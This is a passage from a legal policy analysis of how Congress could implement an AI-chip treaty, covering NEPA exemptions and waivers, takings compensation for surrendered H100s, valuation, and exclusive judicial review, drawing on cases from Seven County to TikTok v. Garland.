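In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court made NEPA lawsuits harder to win. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The majority told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what to study and said that agencies need not examine the effects of separate projects. It added that a flaw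 in a study does not necessarily justify cancelling a project.

Under *Seven County*, a neighbour would struggle to stop a data centre for the chips by arguing that BIS should have studied the gas wells that would fuel a distant power station. The decision would help BIS much less if it had done no study at all, and it does not affect the Clean Air Act, state permits or local zoning. It would not have saved the Army's stockpile programme much time, because the Army won its main NEPA cases under the older, less deferential law.

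### Exemptions, deemed compliance and waivers

Congress could remove most of the remaining NEPA risk with a firm deadline. In *Flint Ridge Development Co. v. Scenic Rivers Association* (1976), the Supreme Court excused an agency from writing an environmental impact statement because another statute gave it only 30 days to act on a developer's filing. A chip statute that required BIS to collect the chips within 120 days should have the same effect. An express exemption for orders to monitor, move, store or shred chips would be safer, since nobody would have to litigate whether the deadlines conflicted.

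Congress can also declare that a project has satisfied a law, rather than exempt the project from it. Lawyers call this deemed compliance. In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that did this for logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lived. In June 2023 Congress approved all the remaining federal permits for the Mountain Valley gas pipeline in Virginia and West Virginia. A federal appeals court still halted construction that July, but the Supreme Court lifted the orders within about two weeks. Deemed compliance works best for a few named projects that regulators have already studied. Congress could use it for receiving sites chosen before ratification, but it could not name sites that BIS had not yet found.

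The statute needs a separate clause on state and local laws. A town might refuse to let a warehouse store AI servers, or a state might try to keep valuable hardware from leaving. The Tenth Circuit's decision suggests that a detailed federal programme would eventually prevail over such rules, but seven years is too long to wait for a ruling. Congress should expressly override any state or local law that would prevent an owner from obeying a BIS order. The Constitution bars Congress from commandeering state governments, so the statute should make any permit unnecessary rather than order state officials to issue it.

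The most powerful tool is a general waiver. The REAL ID Act of 2005 lets the secretary of homeland security waive "all legal requirements" when the secretary considers this necessary to build border barriers quickly. In October 2007 a federal judge temporarily stopped a fence in Arizona's San Pedro conservation area because the government had probably not studied the fence's effects properly. Sixteen days later Secretary Michael Chertoff waived the environmental laws, and work resumed. Courts have since upheld the waiver power against several constitutional challenges.

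A similar power would be useful for chips because nobody can predict every law that might block a move, but the stockpile record only weakly supports it. Judges caused little of that delay, and a waiver would not have made the prototype incinerator work or paid for the Colorado plant. A waiver also could not supply 100 megawatts of electricity. It might also turn neighbours against the treaty, and the campaign against incineration showed how long opponents can delay a programme once Congress takes their side. People living beside a data centre would lose protection from turbine exhaust even if the exhaust was unrelated to the delay.

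Under a more limited model in federal waste law, the president may exempt a federal facility for up to a year at a time if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States", and must report each exemption to Congress. Presidents have used this power for a secret Air Force base in Nevada. A chip statute could extend the power to private receiving sites but require the president to name the site and the law being waived, publish the reasons and renew the waiver every 180 days. The waiver should not cover pollution limits on generators. If a site cannot get clean enough power in time, BIS can store the chips there switched off.

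## Compensation and the claim for money in place of an injunction

Many owners ordered to surrender their chips will object that the government is taking their property without paying for it. The government may have to pay them a great deal, but the objection should not usually stop the transfer, because American courts generally refuse to block a federal taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. Congress could lose the benefit of that rule by drafting the law carelessly.

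### Why a claim for money usually rules out an injunction

The argument has four steps:

- The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use, but requires just compensation.
- The government may pay later, as long as the owner has a "reasonable, certain and adequate" way to get the money.
- A suit in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act of 1887 provides one.
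- Courts issue injunctions only when money would not be an adequate remedy.

An owner whose only complaint is that the government has not paid must therefore hand over the chips and sue for compensation. If the court finds no taking, the owner gets nothing, but it also had no takings argument for an injunction.

The rule developed over a century. Early American courts had no general way to award compensation, so they protected owners by ordering officials off the land. State courts began awarding money in the 1870s and stopped granting these injunctions. In *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the federal government when a landowner tried to stop a flood-control project on the Mississippi.

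The railway litigation of the 1970s is the closest parallel to a chip programme. After eight railroads in the north-east and midwest went bankrupt, Congress passed a law in 1973 to transfer many of their lines to a new private company, Conrail. The old railroads would be paid largely in Conrail securities, and until the transfer they could not freely close lines that lost money. The largest, Penn Central, had lost about $851 million since mid-1970. Its investors argued that the law was using up their property before the transfer and would pay for the rest in securities of doubtful value. A lower court blocked the plan.

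In the Supreme Court's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), seven of the nine justices voted to lift the injunction. The railway law did not mention the Tucker Act, and it capped several kinds of spending. The lower court had looked for evidence that Congress wanted to let owners sue for more. The majority instead asked whether Congress had withdrawn an existing right to sue, and found that neither the law's silence on the Tucker Act nor its spending caps showed that Congress had done so.

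Conrail took over the rail lines in April 1976, years before the price was settled. In 1977 a special court under Judge Henry Friendly was still considering whether the government could pay in anything other than cash. Penn Central settled for about $2.1 billion in 1980.

The Supreme Court stated the rule more generally in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), holding that courts may not block a taking for public use, "duly authorized by law", when the owner can sue for compensation later. A 1978 law let the EPA use Monsanto's pesticide safety data to assess competitors' products and publish some of the data. A lower court blocked the law as a taking of trade secrets, and the Supreme Court reversed. It also held that Congress could require Monsanto to go through arbitration before suing. Congress could likewise require chip owners to use a claims office before suing.

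The Supreme Court changed part of the theory in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), after a Pennsylvania township ordered Rose Mary Knick to open a small graveyard on her farm to the public during the day. The Court held, five to four, that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying. Courts often stop constitutional violations with injunctions, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that there is "no basis to enjoin" a taking as long as owners can obtain compensation.

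Roberts also wrote that blocking the government would "ordinarily" be inappropriate, which leaves room for exceptions. Justice Thomas went further in a separate opinion, which no other justice joined. SCOTUSblog's *Court overrules takings precedent, allowing more suits in federal court* describes his rejection of what he called the "sue me" approach to takings.

Congress would not have to set aside money for these lawsuits in the chip statute. In *Preseault v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990), a case about turning disused railways into trails, the Supreme Court treated the Tucker Act as an implied promise to pay that individual laws need not repeat. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court awards against the government. Paying owners without a lawsuit would still require a separate appropriation.

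### How an owner could still get an injunction

Congress might accidentally withdraw owners' right to claim compensation under the Tucker Act. The Agriculture Department fined Marvin and Laura Horne, raisin growers in California, for refusing to set aside part of their crop for a federal programme. In 2013 the Supreme Court let them argue, as a defence to the fine, that the programme was a taking. Echeverria's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2013) explains that the farm law was one of the relatively few statutes that had withdrawn the Tucker Act claim. If a chip statute did the same, an owner could keep its servers, wait for a penalty and then raise the taking as a defence.

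An exclusive-review clause could cause this problem. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, has twice dismissed takings claims because the Communications Act has its own system for reviewing regulators' decisions. It did so in 2018 in a case brought by Alpine PCS, a company that had lost its wireless licences, and again in *Sandwich Isles Communications v. United States* (2021). Both companies could have raised their takings claims in the court that reviewed the regulator's decision.

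In *Ligado Networks LLC v. United States* (2026), the Federal Circuit allowed a similar claim to proceed because Ligado accepted the terms of its radio licence and challenged only what the Defense Department and other agencies did afterward. A chip owner would be challenging BIS's order itself, so the claim would be closer to the cases that the court dismissed. Congress should therefore state that the exclusive-review clause does not bar Tucker Act claims for money.

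Charging owners for the programme would create a different risk, that a court would block the charge with an injunction. In 1992 Congress made companies that had once employed coal miners pay for the miners' health care in retirement. Eastern Enterprises, which had left the coal business decades earlier, asked for an injunction. In the Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), Justice O'Connor and three colleagues thought an injunction was appropriate, because it would be pointless to collect money from a company and then let it sue to get the same money back. A fifth justice agreed that the charge was unconstitutional, but for a different reason.

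O'Connor contrasted such charges with laws that burden "real or physical property". An order to surrender servers would burden physical property, so the owner would normally have to sue for money. A requirement that the owner pay for cameras, transport or shredding looks more like the charge on Eastern, and the owner might persuade a judge to block it. This is another reason for the government to pay those costs.

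The rule against injunctions also assumes that the taking is lawful apart from the lack of payment. If BIS ordered a gamer to surrender cards that the statute exempted, a court could cancel the order however much BIS offered to pay. The government might then have to pay for the period before the court acted. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention banned many evictions, which the Supreme Court found it had no authority to do. Landlords sued for compensation, but the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case on the ground that an unauthorised act could not be a taking, as Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium* recounts.

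The Federal Circuit reversed in August 2024, reasoning that an act within the general scope of officials' duties can be a taking even if it later proves unlawful. The court declined to reconsider in June 2025. One opinion in the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025) predicted that the question would "linger" until the Supreme Court settled it. The U.S. Solicitor General's *United States v. Darby Development* (2025) requested more time to appeal, but the Federal Circuit was still applying its rule in March 2026.

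An argument that the taking is not for public use would probably fail. The Boston biotechnology firm might object that its servers were going to a data centre owned by a large cloud company, which would earn fees for running them. But in *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a programme that most directly benefited Monsanto's competitors, because a taking needs only a "conceivable public character". Preventing a catastrophe easily meets that test.

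An owner might also raise objections unrelated to property, such as that BIS denied it a hearing or searched its building illegally. An AI laboratory might argue that limits on training restrict its freedom of speech. Money does not necessarily remedy these injuries, so the Tucker Act does not prevent a judge from issuing an injunction. Following fair procedures is the best protection against such claims.

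### Why section 103 of the 1998 Act fits badly

Section 103 of the 1998 Act has its own rules for takings claims. Copying them would be a mistake because they mainly address the chemical industry's fear that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets.

One useful sentence in the section treats anything that American officials or OPCW inspectors do "pursuant to or under the color of" the Act as action by the United States for a public purpose. Similar wording in a chip statute would make the United States responsible for takings by the Technical Body's staff. Without it, the government might argue that an owner should seek compensation from an international body that American courts cannot reach.

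The U.S. Congress also required owners to give the State Department a year's notice before suing in the Court of Federal Claims. If an owner files sooner, the court must put the case on hold. The State Department uses the year to seek redress by diplomacy and other means, which makes sense if a foreign inspector has stolen a formula. But if BIS has collected an owner's servers on the orders of Congress, there is no foreign party to seek redress from, and a small company could run out of cash while it waited.

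The rule on proof is worse. In "any civil action" for a taking under the section, the owner must first present evidence that an OPCW official or inspector took or disclosed its confidential information. The government must then disprove the claim. A firm whose servers BIS had shredded could not present that evidence, because its complaint would not involve confidential information. Read literally, the section would leave the firm without a claim. The firm could then argue that money was unavailable and ask for an injunction. A court would probably avoid this reading, because the Supreme Court was reluctant in the railway case to find that Congress had withdrawn a claim, but the dispute could take months to resolve.

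Congress also ordered sanctions, including an asset freeze, lasting at least ten years against any foreign inspector whose conduct makes the United States liable for a taking. The president may waive the sanctions on foreign governments but not on individuals. In a chip programme, a Chinese inspector could face sanctions for doing what the treaty required.

Section 103 has no method for valuing goods, no advance payment and no deadline for paying. A chip statute could borrow the section's rule on proof, but only for claims over leaked model weights. An AI company could rarely prove how its weights leaked, so it is fair to make the government disprove a plausible claim.

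The government's liability for a leak might depend on what it had promised. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found a possible taking only for data the company submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law expressly guaranteed confidentiality. Without that guarantee, the company could not reasonably have expected secrecy. Even without a promise, an AI company would have a stronger case than Monsanto did, because it would be forced to admit inspectors, whereas Monsanto chose to apply for pesticide approvals.

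### When owners receive nothing

When *Horne* returned to the Supreme Court in 2015, the justices held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land. The ruling is the owners' best precedent. If BIS moves servers to another building, it has taken possession of them even if the owner keeps title.

The government's best precedents come from bans on bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms bureau classified them as machine guns. Owners had until 26 March 2019 to destroy or surrender as many as 520,000 of them, and the government paid nothing.

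Bump stock owners sued the federal government for compensation and lost. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit reasoned that federal law had long banned most private possession of machine guns, so the owners had never had a right to keep bump stocks. Three years later, in *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks were not machine guns. By then, most owners had presumably given up or destroyed their bump stocks, even though they had been lawful all along.

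*McCutchen* would not help a chip agency much, because no existing law casts doubt on an owner's right to keep an H100. *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a case about Maryland's own ban, is more of a threat to chip owners. A divided federal appeals court found no taking because the state had banned the devices without requiring owners to hand them to anyone. Congress might try to avoid paying compensation in the same way, by banning possession of covered clusters and telling owners to get rid of them. That would be unfair, and it would also be risky for the treaty, because owners who expected no compensation would have a strong reason to hide their chips or ship them abroad.

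### What 1,024 H100s would be worth

Courts normally award the property's market value on the date of the taking, meaning the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Congress can offer a price but cannot make it final, because the Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893) that judges decide what compensation is just.

A treaty would affect the price of AI chips before any were collected, and US courts have rules for such effects. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land to reroute a railway around the future Shasta Dam. The Supreme Court held that owners could not be compensated for increases in value that the project itself had caused, once the government was committed to it and the land was likely to be needed. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a steam tug requisitioned during the Second World War,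 the Court excluded the part of the tug's price that came from the government's own urgent demand for tugs. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), it said courts must also ignore a fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking.

Suppose a cloud company owns 1,024 H100s that it bought new two years ago for $31,250 each, in line with the estimate by Scher and colleagues. The other two prices in the table are assumptions for illustration.

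| Basis | Price per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $31,250 | $32.0 million |
| Market price just before the treaty's announcement, assuming a loss of 40 percent in two years | $18,750 | $19.2 million |
| Market price after a ban, assuming buyers want only parts | $1,563 | $1.6 million |

The middle figure is closest to what the law requires. The original cost is too high if the chips have lost value with age, and the last figure would let the government benefit from the price drop its own announcement caused. But the 40 percent discount is only a guess, and the market is volatile. During a shortage, a used H100 might sell for much more.

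The government would have one good argument for paying less. A limit on training applies to everyone and probably takes nobody's property, so BIS could argue that owners should receive only the chips' value for lawful uses. Owners would reply that the training limit and the surrender order belong to the same programme. The statute could settle much of this in advance by basing compensation on average resale prices from the 90 days before formal negotiations began, with a deduction for ordinary ageing. If the treaty made chips scarcer and pushed prices up, *Cors* suggests that owners could not claim the increase.

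Compensation usually excludes lost profits. When the Army took farmland in Maryland during the First World War, a family lost its business of growing and canning a special kind of corn. The Supreme Court held in *Mitchell v. United States* (1925) that the government owed them for the land but not for the business. At $2 an hour per chip, the cloud company's 1,024 H100s could earn up to $17.9 million a year before costs. The company could not add that to the $19.2 million, because the price of a chip already reflects what a buyer expects to earn from it. But it could use its earnings to argue that $19.2 million was too low.

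The rules are different if the government uses the property only temporarily. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for more than three years. The Court required it to pay rent and compensation for the customers the owner lost meanwhile. If BIS moved the 1,024 chips and returned them to service after 90 days, their rental value at $2 per chip per hour would be about $4.4 million. Letting owners keep title and reconnecting their chips quickly could therefore cost much less than buying them.

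### Lenders and customers

Much of the compensation might go to lenders. CoreWeave borrowed against Nvidia chips in 2023 and took on another $7.5 billion of debt in 2024. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took unfinished hulls from a boatbuilder that had defaulted on a Navy contract. Unpaid suppliers held liens on the hulls, legal claims they could have enforced by having the hulls sold. The Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the suppliers for the value of those liens.

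If the cloud company still owed $24 million on its 1,024 chips, the lender would receive the entire $19.2 million, and the company would probably still owe $4.8 million. An owner in that position might prefer bankruptcy to cooperation. Congress could offer these owners extra help, but the Constitution does not require the government to cover the part of a loan that exceeds the property's value.

A company that leases chips for a fixed period may also deserve a share of the compensation. If it pays $1.50 an hour for chips that now rent for $2, the rest of its lease has value. Courts typically value the property as a whole and then divide the money between the owner and the leaseholder, so that the government does not pay twice.

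Customers with only a contract for computing time would probably get no compensation from the government. During the First World War, the U.S. government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, and a buyer lost a valuable contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court found that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A hospital that had paid in advance for cloud computing would have to ask the cloud company for a refund.

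### Three ways to pay

| Method | Existing example | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price schedule | New Zealand's gun buyback | Fast once officials have set the prices | Inaccurate for unusual hardware |
| Advance deposit | Federal land purchases under a 1931 law | Title passes when the government files papers in court and deposits its estimate | The law covers only land |
| Negotiated purchase | Ordinary government buying | Weeks or months for each seller | Owners can hold out for more |

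Congress should combine a price schedule with a deposit. BIS could publish prices by chip model and age, then pay the owner 75 percent of the listed price on the day it took title. The owner of the tug in *Cors* was entitled to 75 percent of the government's valuation while he sued for more, whereas owners received half under the 1946 atomic energy law. At 75 percent, the cloud company would get $14.4 million at once. If a lender had a claim on the chips, BIS could pay the money into court, where it would stay until a judge divided it.

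A generous deposit carries some risk for owners. In *Miller*, landowners withdrew more from the government's deposit than the jury later awarded and had to repay the difference. A chip statute could waive repayment of small amounts so that a university would not be afraid to spend the money.

The remaining dispute could take years. Ligado sued in October 2023, and in March 2026 the Federal Circuit had still not decided whether its radio licence counted as property. Chip owners should have less trouble showing that their chips are property because they bought ordinary goods. The statute should still provide for interest from the date the chips are collected and give a claims office perhaps 60 days to make a final offer before the owner may sue.

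If the treaty required the government to buy the chips of the few companies with the largest holdings, negotiated purchase would work best for them. An owner who agrees to a price can waive any further claim, which the government cannot demand from someone who accepts only a deposit. BIS might reach agreements with ten such companies in 120 days, but not with thousands of smaller owners.

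## Judicial review: which court, by when, and with what power to stop an order

An owner whose only complaint is about payment will rarely persuade a judge to halt a transfer, because it can sue for the money later. But an owner might also argue that BIS misread the statute, refused it a hearing or took orders from an international body, and ask a court to stop the transfer until the case ends. Such a case could easily outlast the 120 days that the draft agreement allows. Congress therefore has to decide which court hears these cases, how soon the owner must file, and what happens to the chips in the meantime.

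### When a judge may stop an order

The usual test for a preliminary injunction comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). Environmental groups wanted the Navy to study how its sonar training off southern California affected whales and dolphins. A judge allowed the training to go on only under restrictions, including a rule that crews shut off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had appealed. It held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show four things:

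- it is likely to win the case
- without the injunction, it is likely to suffer irreparable harm before the court decides
- the balance of hardships is in its favour
- the injunction is in the public interest

The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, a standard the justices thought too lenient. The justices decided the case on the last two factors, relying on senior officers' evidence that crews needed realistic practice at finding enemy submarines.

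In a chip case, the government would submit similar statements about the danger of missing a treaty deadline. A judge might give them less weight. The Court in *Winter* deferred to military judgment and noted that the Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years. A programme to consolidate AI chips would be new, and its effects on owners would be harder to predict.

Destroying chips differs from moving them most on the question of irreparable harm. If BIS sends the Boston biotechnology firm's servers to Virginia and the firm later wins, a judge can order BIS to return them, which would be impossible if they had been shredded. The government would reply that H100s are mass-produced and that the firm could buy replacements with its compensation, but that argument would be weak if the treaty had made replacements unlawful or impossible to find. A judge might also worry that shredding the chips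 would end the case before the court had decided it.

Congress could deal with most of this by making BIS keep collected chips in storage until the owner's case is over.

Moving chips can also do lasting damage to a business. In the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), an executive of the video app swore that a ban lasting only days or weeks would irreversibly harm its reputation. A cloud company whose customers left during a move could make the same argument. But TikTok did not get an injunction, and the law it challenged is a useful model for a chip statute.

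### The parts of an exclusive-review clause

In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American app stores and web hosts that distributed it. Section 3 of that law, a short clause giving one court exclusive power to hear challenges, leaves two important matters open.

| Part | TikTok law | Possible chip statute |
|---|---|---|
| Court | D.C. Circuit only | D.C. Circuit for challenges to the statute and rules; local federal courts for disputed facts |
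| Filing deadline | 165 days after enactment, or 90 days after a later government action | 30 days after enactment, or 15 days after the owner receives an order |
| Claims covered | Any challenge to the law or to action under it | The same, naming constitutional claims and excluding claims for money |
| Later defences | Not mentioned | No general attack on the rules in an enforcement case, with exceptions |
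| Interim relief | Not mentioned | A separate rule for each kind of order |

Congress should not copy the 165-day deadline for filing suit. If the chip statute and the treaty took effect together, an owner could sue as late as 45 days after the treaty's deadline.

Using one appeals court prevents conflicting orders, but it also means that no trial court hears the evidence first. As the Congressional Research Service explains, TikTok and the other challengers had to take their claims and evidence straight to the D.C. Circuit. That worked because the main dispute was about law. The challengers had asked the court to appoint a special master, an outside expert who can gather evidence, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the law without one.

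Chip cases would raise more questions of fact. If BIS counted 22 H100s at a university that had reported 14, a court would have to hear witnesses, which appeals courts are not set up to do. Federal district judges could decide such disputes quickly if the statute barred them from ruling on whether the rules were valid.

### Which claims Congress can send there

Drafters should list the claims that a judicial review clause covers, because courts read vague clauses narrowly. In one case, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Axon Enterprise for buying a competitor. The law allowed a company to go to an appeals court after the commission issued a final order, but Axon sued in a federal trial court before then, arguing that the commission's structure was unconstitutional.

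In *Axon Enterprise v. Federal Trade Commission* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously let the suit proceed. It reasoned that having to go through an illegitimate proceeding was itself the harm, and that a later appeal could not undo it. If a chip clause covered only "final orders", an owner could likewise go to any trial court and argue that BIS's hearing officers held their posts unlawfully or that Congress had handed power to the Technical Body.

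Congress would be on far safer ground sending constitutional claims to one court than barring them entirely. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told it that he was gay. The law let the director fire anyone when the director thought it advisable, and the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether the director had applied that standard correctly. But they could hear the employee's constitutional claims. The Court said that Congress would have to be very clear if it meant to exclude such claims, and that a law that left no court to hear them would raise a serious constitutional question.

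### Defences raised after the deadline

An owner might ignore the filing deadline, keep its servers and then argue in an enforcement case that the chip limit was never valid. During the Second World War, Congress blocked this tactic for price controls. A seller had 60 days to protest a price regulation and could then take the matter to a special court. No other court could consider whether the regulation was valid.

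Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, was convicted of selling beef above the maximum price. He had never protested the regulation, and the trial judge refused to hear his argument that it was invalid. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Justice Rutledge, dissenting, accepted that Congress could choose which court heard a challenge, but not that it could make a judge convict someone while forbidding the judge to consider whether the regulation was constitutional.

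A chip statute would need the same explicit wording. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a chiropractic practice sued over advertisements sent by fax. The Federal Communications Commission had issued an order interpreting the law to exclude online fax services, and a 1950 statute gave appeals courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to determine whether such orders were valid. The lower courts thought this statute required them to accept the commission's reading. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three.

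The majority explained that one sentence of the price-control law gave a special court exclusive power to decide whether a regulation was valid, and another barred every other court from considering the question. The 1950 statute has only the first sentence, so it does not prevent a defendant from challenging an agency's interpretation in a later case. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act do expressly bar later challenges.

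Section 3 of the TikTok law has nothing as explicit as that second sentence. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) notes that an app store facing penalties might still be able to argue that enforcement violated its own free-speech rights.

### How far one judge's order can reach

For years, a single trial judge could suspend a federal policy nationwide. The Supreme Court largely ended that in June 2025, in a case about President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. According to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. CASA, Inc*, the justices held 6–3 that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given the courts. An injunction should go no further than necessary to give complete relief to the people who sued.

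That would greatly help a chip programme. If the Boston firm won an injunction, it would keep its 24 chips while BIS continued collecting everyone else's. But the law firm Weil (2025) points out that judges can still grant nationwide relief through a class action, or where the plaintiff could not otherwise get complete relief. A New Hampshire court certified a nationwide class 13 days after the decision, according to the website *Trump v CASA*. A lawyer for chip owners could likewise try to bring a class action on behalf of everyone with fewer than 100 H100s.

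*CASA* also left open whether the APA allows a court to cancel a rule for everyone. Congress could close both routes by limiting interim orders to the named owner's chips. Immigration law similarly lets only the Supreme Court block certain detention and deportation provisions for more than an individual immigrant. In 2022 the Court held that this restriction bars lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions.

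### How long real cases took

| Dispute | Route | Period measured | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law | One appeals court | Enactment to Supreme Court judgment | 268 |
| Corporate Transparency Act, Texas case | Ordinary trial court | Lawsuit to Supreme Court order on interim relief | 240 |
| Campaign finance law of 2002 | Special three-judge court, then the Supreme Court | Enactment to Supreme Court judgment | 623 |
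| Anthropic designation, D.C. Circuit | One appeals court | Designation to panel ruling | 206 |
| Iranian assets, 1981 | Trial court, then the Supreme Court | Lawsuit to Supreme Court judgment | 65 |

The TikTok case moved quickly because everyone involved had a reason to hurry. TikTok's *Petition for Review of Constitutionality* (2024) reached the D.C. Circuit 13 days after the law was enacted, and both sides proposed a fast schedule. The court heard argument in September and ruled on 6 December. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect.

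An exclusive-review clause can speed up judges, but it cannot make a president enforce a law the courts have upheld. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified progress towards a sale, but the Congressional Research Service found that the order neither cited that provision nor described any progress. Trump renewed the pause several times, and ByteDance did not complete a deal until January 2026.

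The Corporate Transparency Act had no such clause. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, and existing companies had until 1 January 2025 to do so. Federal judges in Oregon and Virginia refused to block it in the autumn of 2024. On 3 December a judge in Texas suspended it nationwide. An appeals court reinstated the requirement on 23 December, and different judges of the same court suspended it again three days later. The Supreme Court lifted the Texas injunction on 23 January 2025, but an order from a second Texas judge kept the reporting rule suspended until mid-February. In March the Treasury exempted domestic companies.

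Companies that had to file a form could put up with this confusion, but a three-day gap in a standstill order would do much more harm.

A clause that names one court will not prevent conflicting rulings if the government acts under two statutes. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an AI company, a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Challenges to a designation under one law go to the D.C. Circuit, but Anthropic could challenge the designation under the other in a California trial court. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the California court had found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

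The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. A Pentagon order of 6 March had allowed at most 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), so that period ended about three weeks before the ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the ruling conflicts with the California decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request.

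The courts were applying different laws, so both could be right, but a chip agency should avoid that position. BIS also has powers under export-control law, so it might cite both that law and the treaty's implementing statute when it freezes a cluster. The exclusive-review clause should therefore cover every order BIS issues to carry out the treaty, whichever statute it relies on.

### Section 503 of the 1998 Act

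Congress foresaw constitutional challenges to chemical inspections, so section 503 of the 1998 Act lets anyone subject to a search under the Act challenge any of its provisions. Trial courts must put these cases ahead of all other civil business except prisoners' challenges to their confinement. Any appeal goes to the full appeals court instead of the usual three-judge panel.

Going straight to the full court saves a step. Anthropic was still waiting in November to learn whether it would get the full-court hearing that section 503 would have given it automatically. But assembling a full court takes time, and the court must hear the case without an earlier opinion that has narrowed the issues.

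The section does not assign challenges to one court, so a dozen trial courts could reach different answers. It also sets no deadline for filing or deciding a case and has no rule for what happens while a case is pending. An owner who objects to reporting but has never faced a search cannot use the section.

The priority was also badly timed. It lasted for the calendar year of enactment and the next two, so it expired at the end of 2000, only nine months after the first company declarations fell due. A chip statute should start any such period on the day owners' duties begin.

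### One lawsuit under three designs

Suppose the Boston firm sues on day 1 of the treaty's 120 days and argues that Congress had no power to order the firm's servers moved. BIS would need a ruling by about day 106, when its last transfer notices are due.

| Design | First ruling | Supreme Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| No special clause | Day 190, on interim relief only | Day 241, still on interim relief only |
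| Section 503 model | Day 61 | Day 181 |
| TikTok model | Day 214 | Day 256 |

The first row uses the pace of the Texas case, and the last uses that of the TikTok case. The middle row is based on the generous assumption that the trial court, the full appeals court and the Supreme Court would each take 60 days. Even at that pace, the appeals court would not rule until day 121.

Courts can go faster, as the Supreme Court did in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. The United States had agreed to transfer Iranian assets by 19 July 1981 as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran. A company with a claim against Iran sued on 28 April to stop the government from carrying out the deal. The Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had ruled and decided for the government on 2 July, 65 days after the company sued. This is the most encouraging precedent for a chip treaty because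 a foreign deadline plainly drove the schedule. But the case raised mostly legal questions, and the justices chose to hurry. Congress can ask courts to move quickly, but it would be reckless to plan a treaty that depends on their doing so.

Starting the litigation early is a better way to gain time. TikTok sued 257 days before its ban was due to take effect. If Congress passed the chip statute nine months before the treaty took effect and required general challenges to be filed within 30 days, the courts could probably settle them before day 1. Disputes over individual orders would still arise during the 120 days, so the statute needs a rule for chips whose owners are in court.

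### What happens to the chips during a case

The simplest rule would forbid courts to delay any order. *Yakus* offers some support for this rule. The price-control law in that case barred the special court from suspending a regulation while it considered a challenge, and the justices accepted that Congress could make sellers bear the burden of a possibly invalid price to protect the public from wartime inflation.

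A complete ban on court relief before chips are destroyed would be risky. A meat dealer who disliked the official price could stop selling, but an owner ordered to surrender its servers has no lawful way to avoid complying. The majority in *McLaughlin* also stressed that the price-control law was a wartime measure. A court might find that the ban violated due process, and then suspend more of the programme than Congress had feared.

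The rule should therefore depend on what the owner stands to lose:

| Order | While the owner's case is pending |
|---|---|
| Declare chips, or keep them in place | No court may suspend the duty |
| Move chips | A court may delay the move for that owner only, if the owner accepts seals and cameras; the delay ends after 30 days unless the court renews it |
| Destroy chips | BIS must wait |

The condition in the second row matters most. If inspectors can monitor the Boston firm's servers in Boston, the government can meet its monitoring deadline and the judge can take longer to decide. Negotiators would have to allow this in the treaty, because the draft agreement's timetable provides for moving small clusters. The 30-day limit has a precedent in litigation over prison conditions, where preliminary injunctions expire after 90 days unless the court makes them final.

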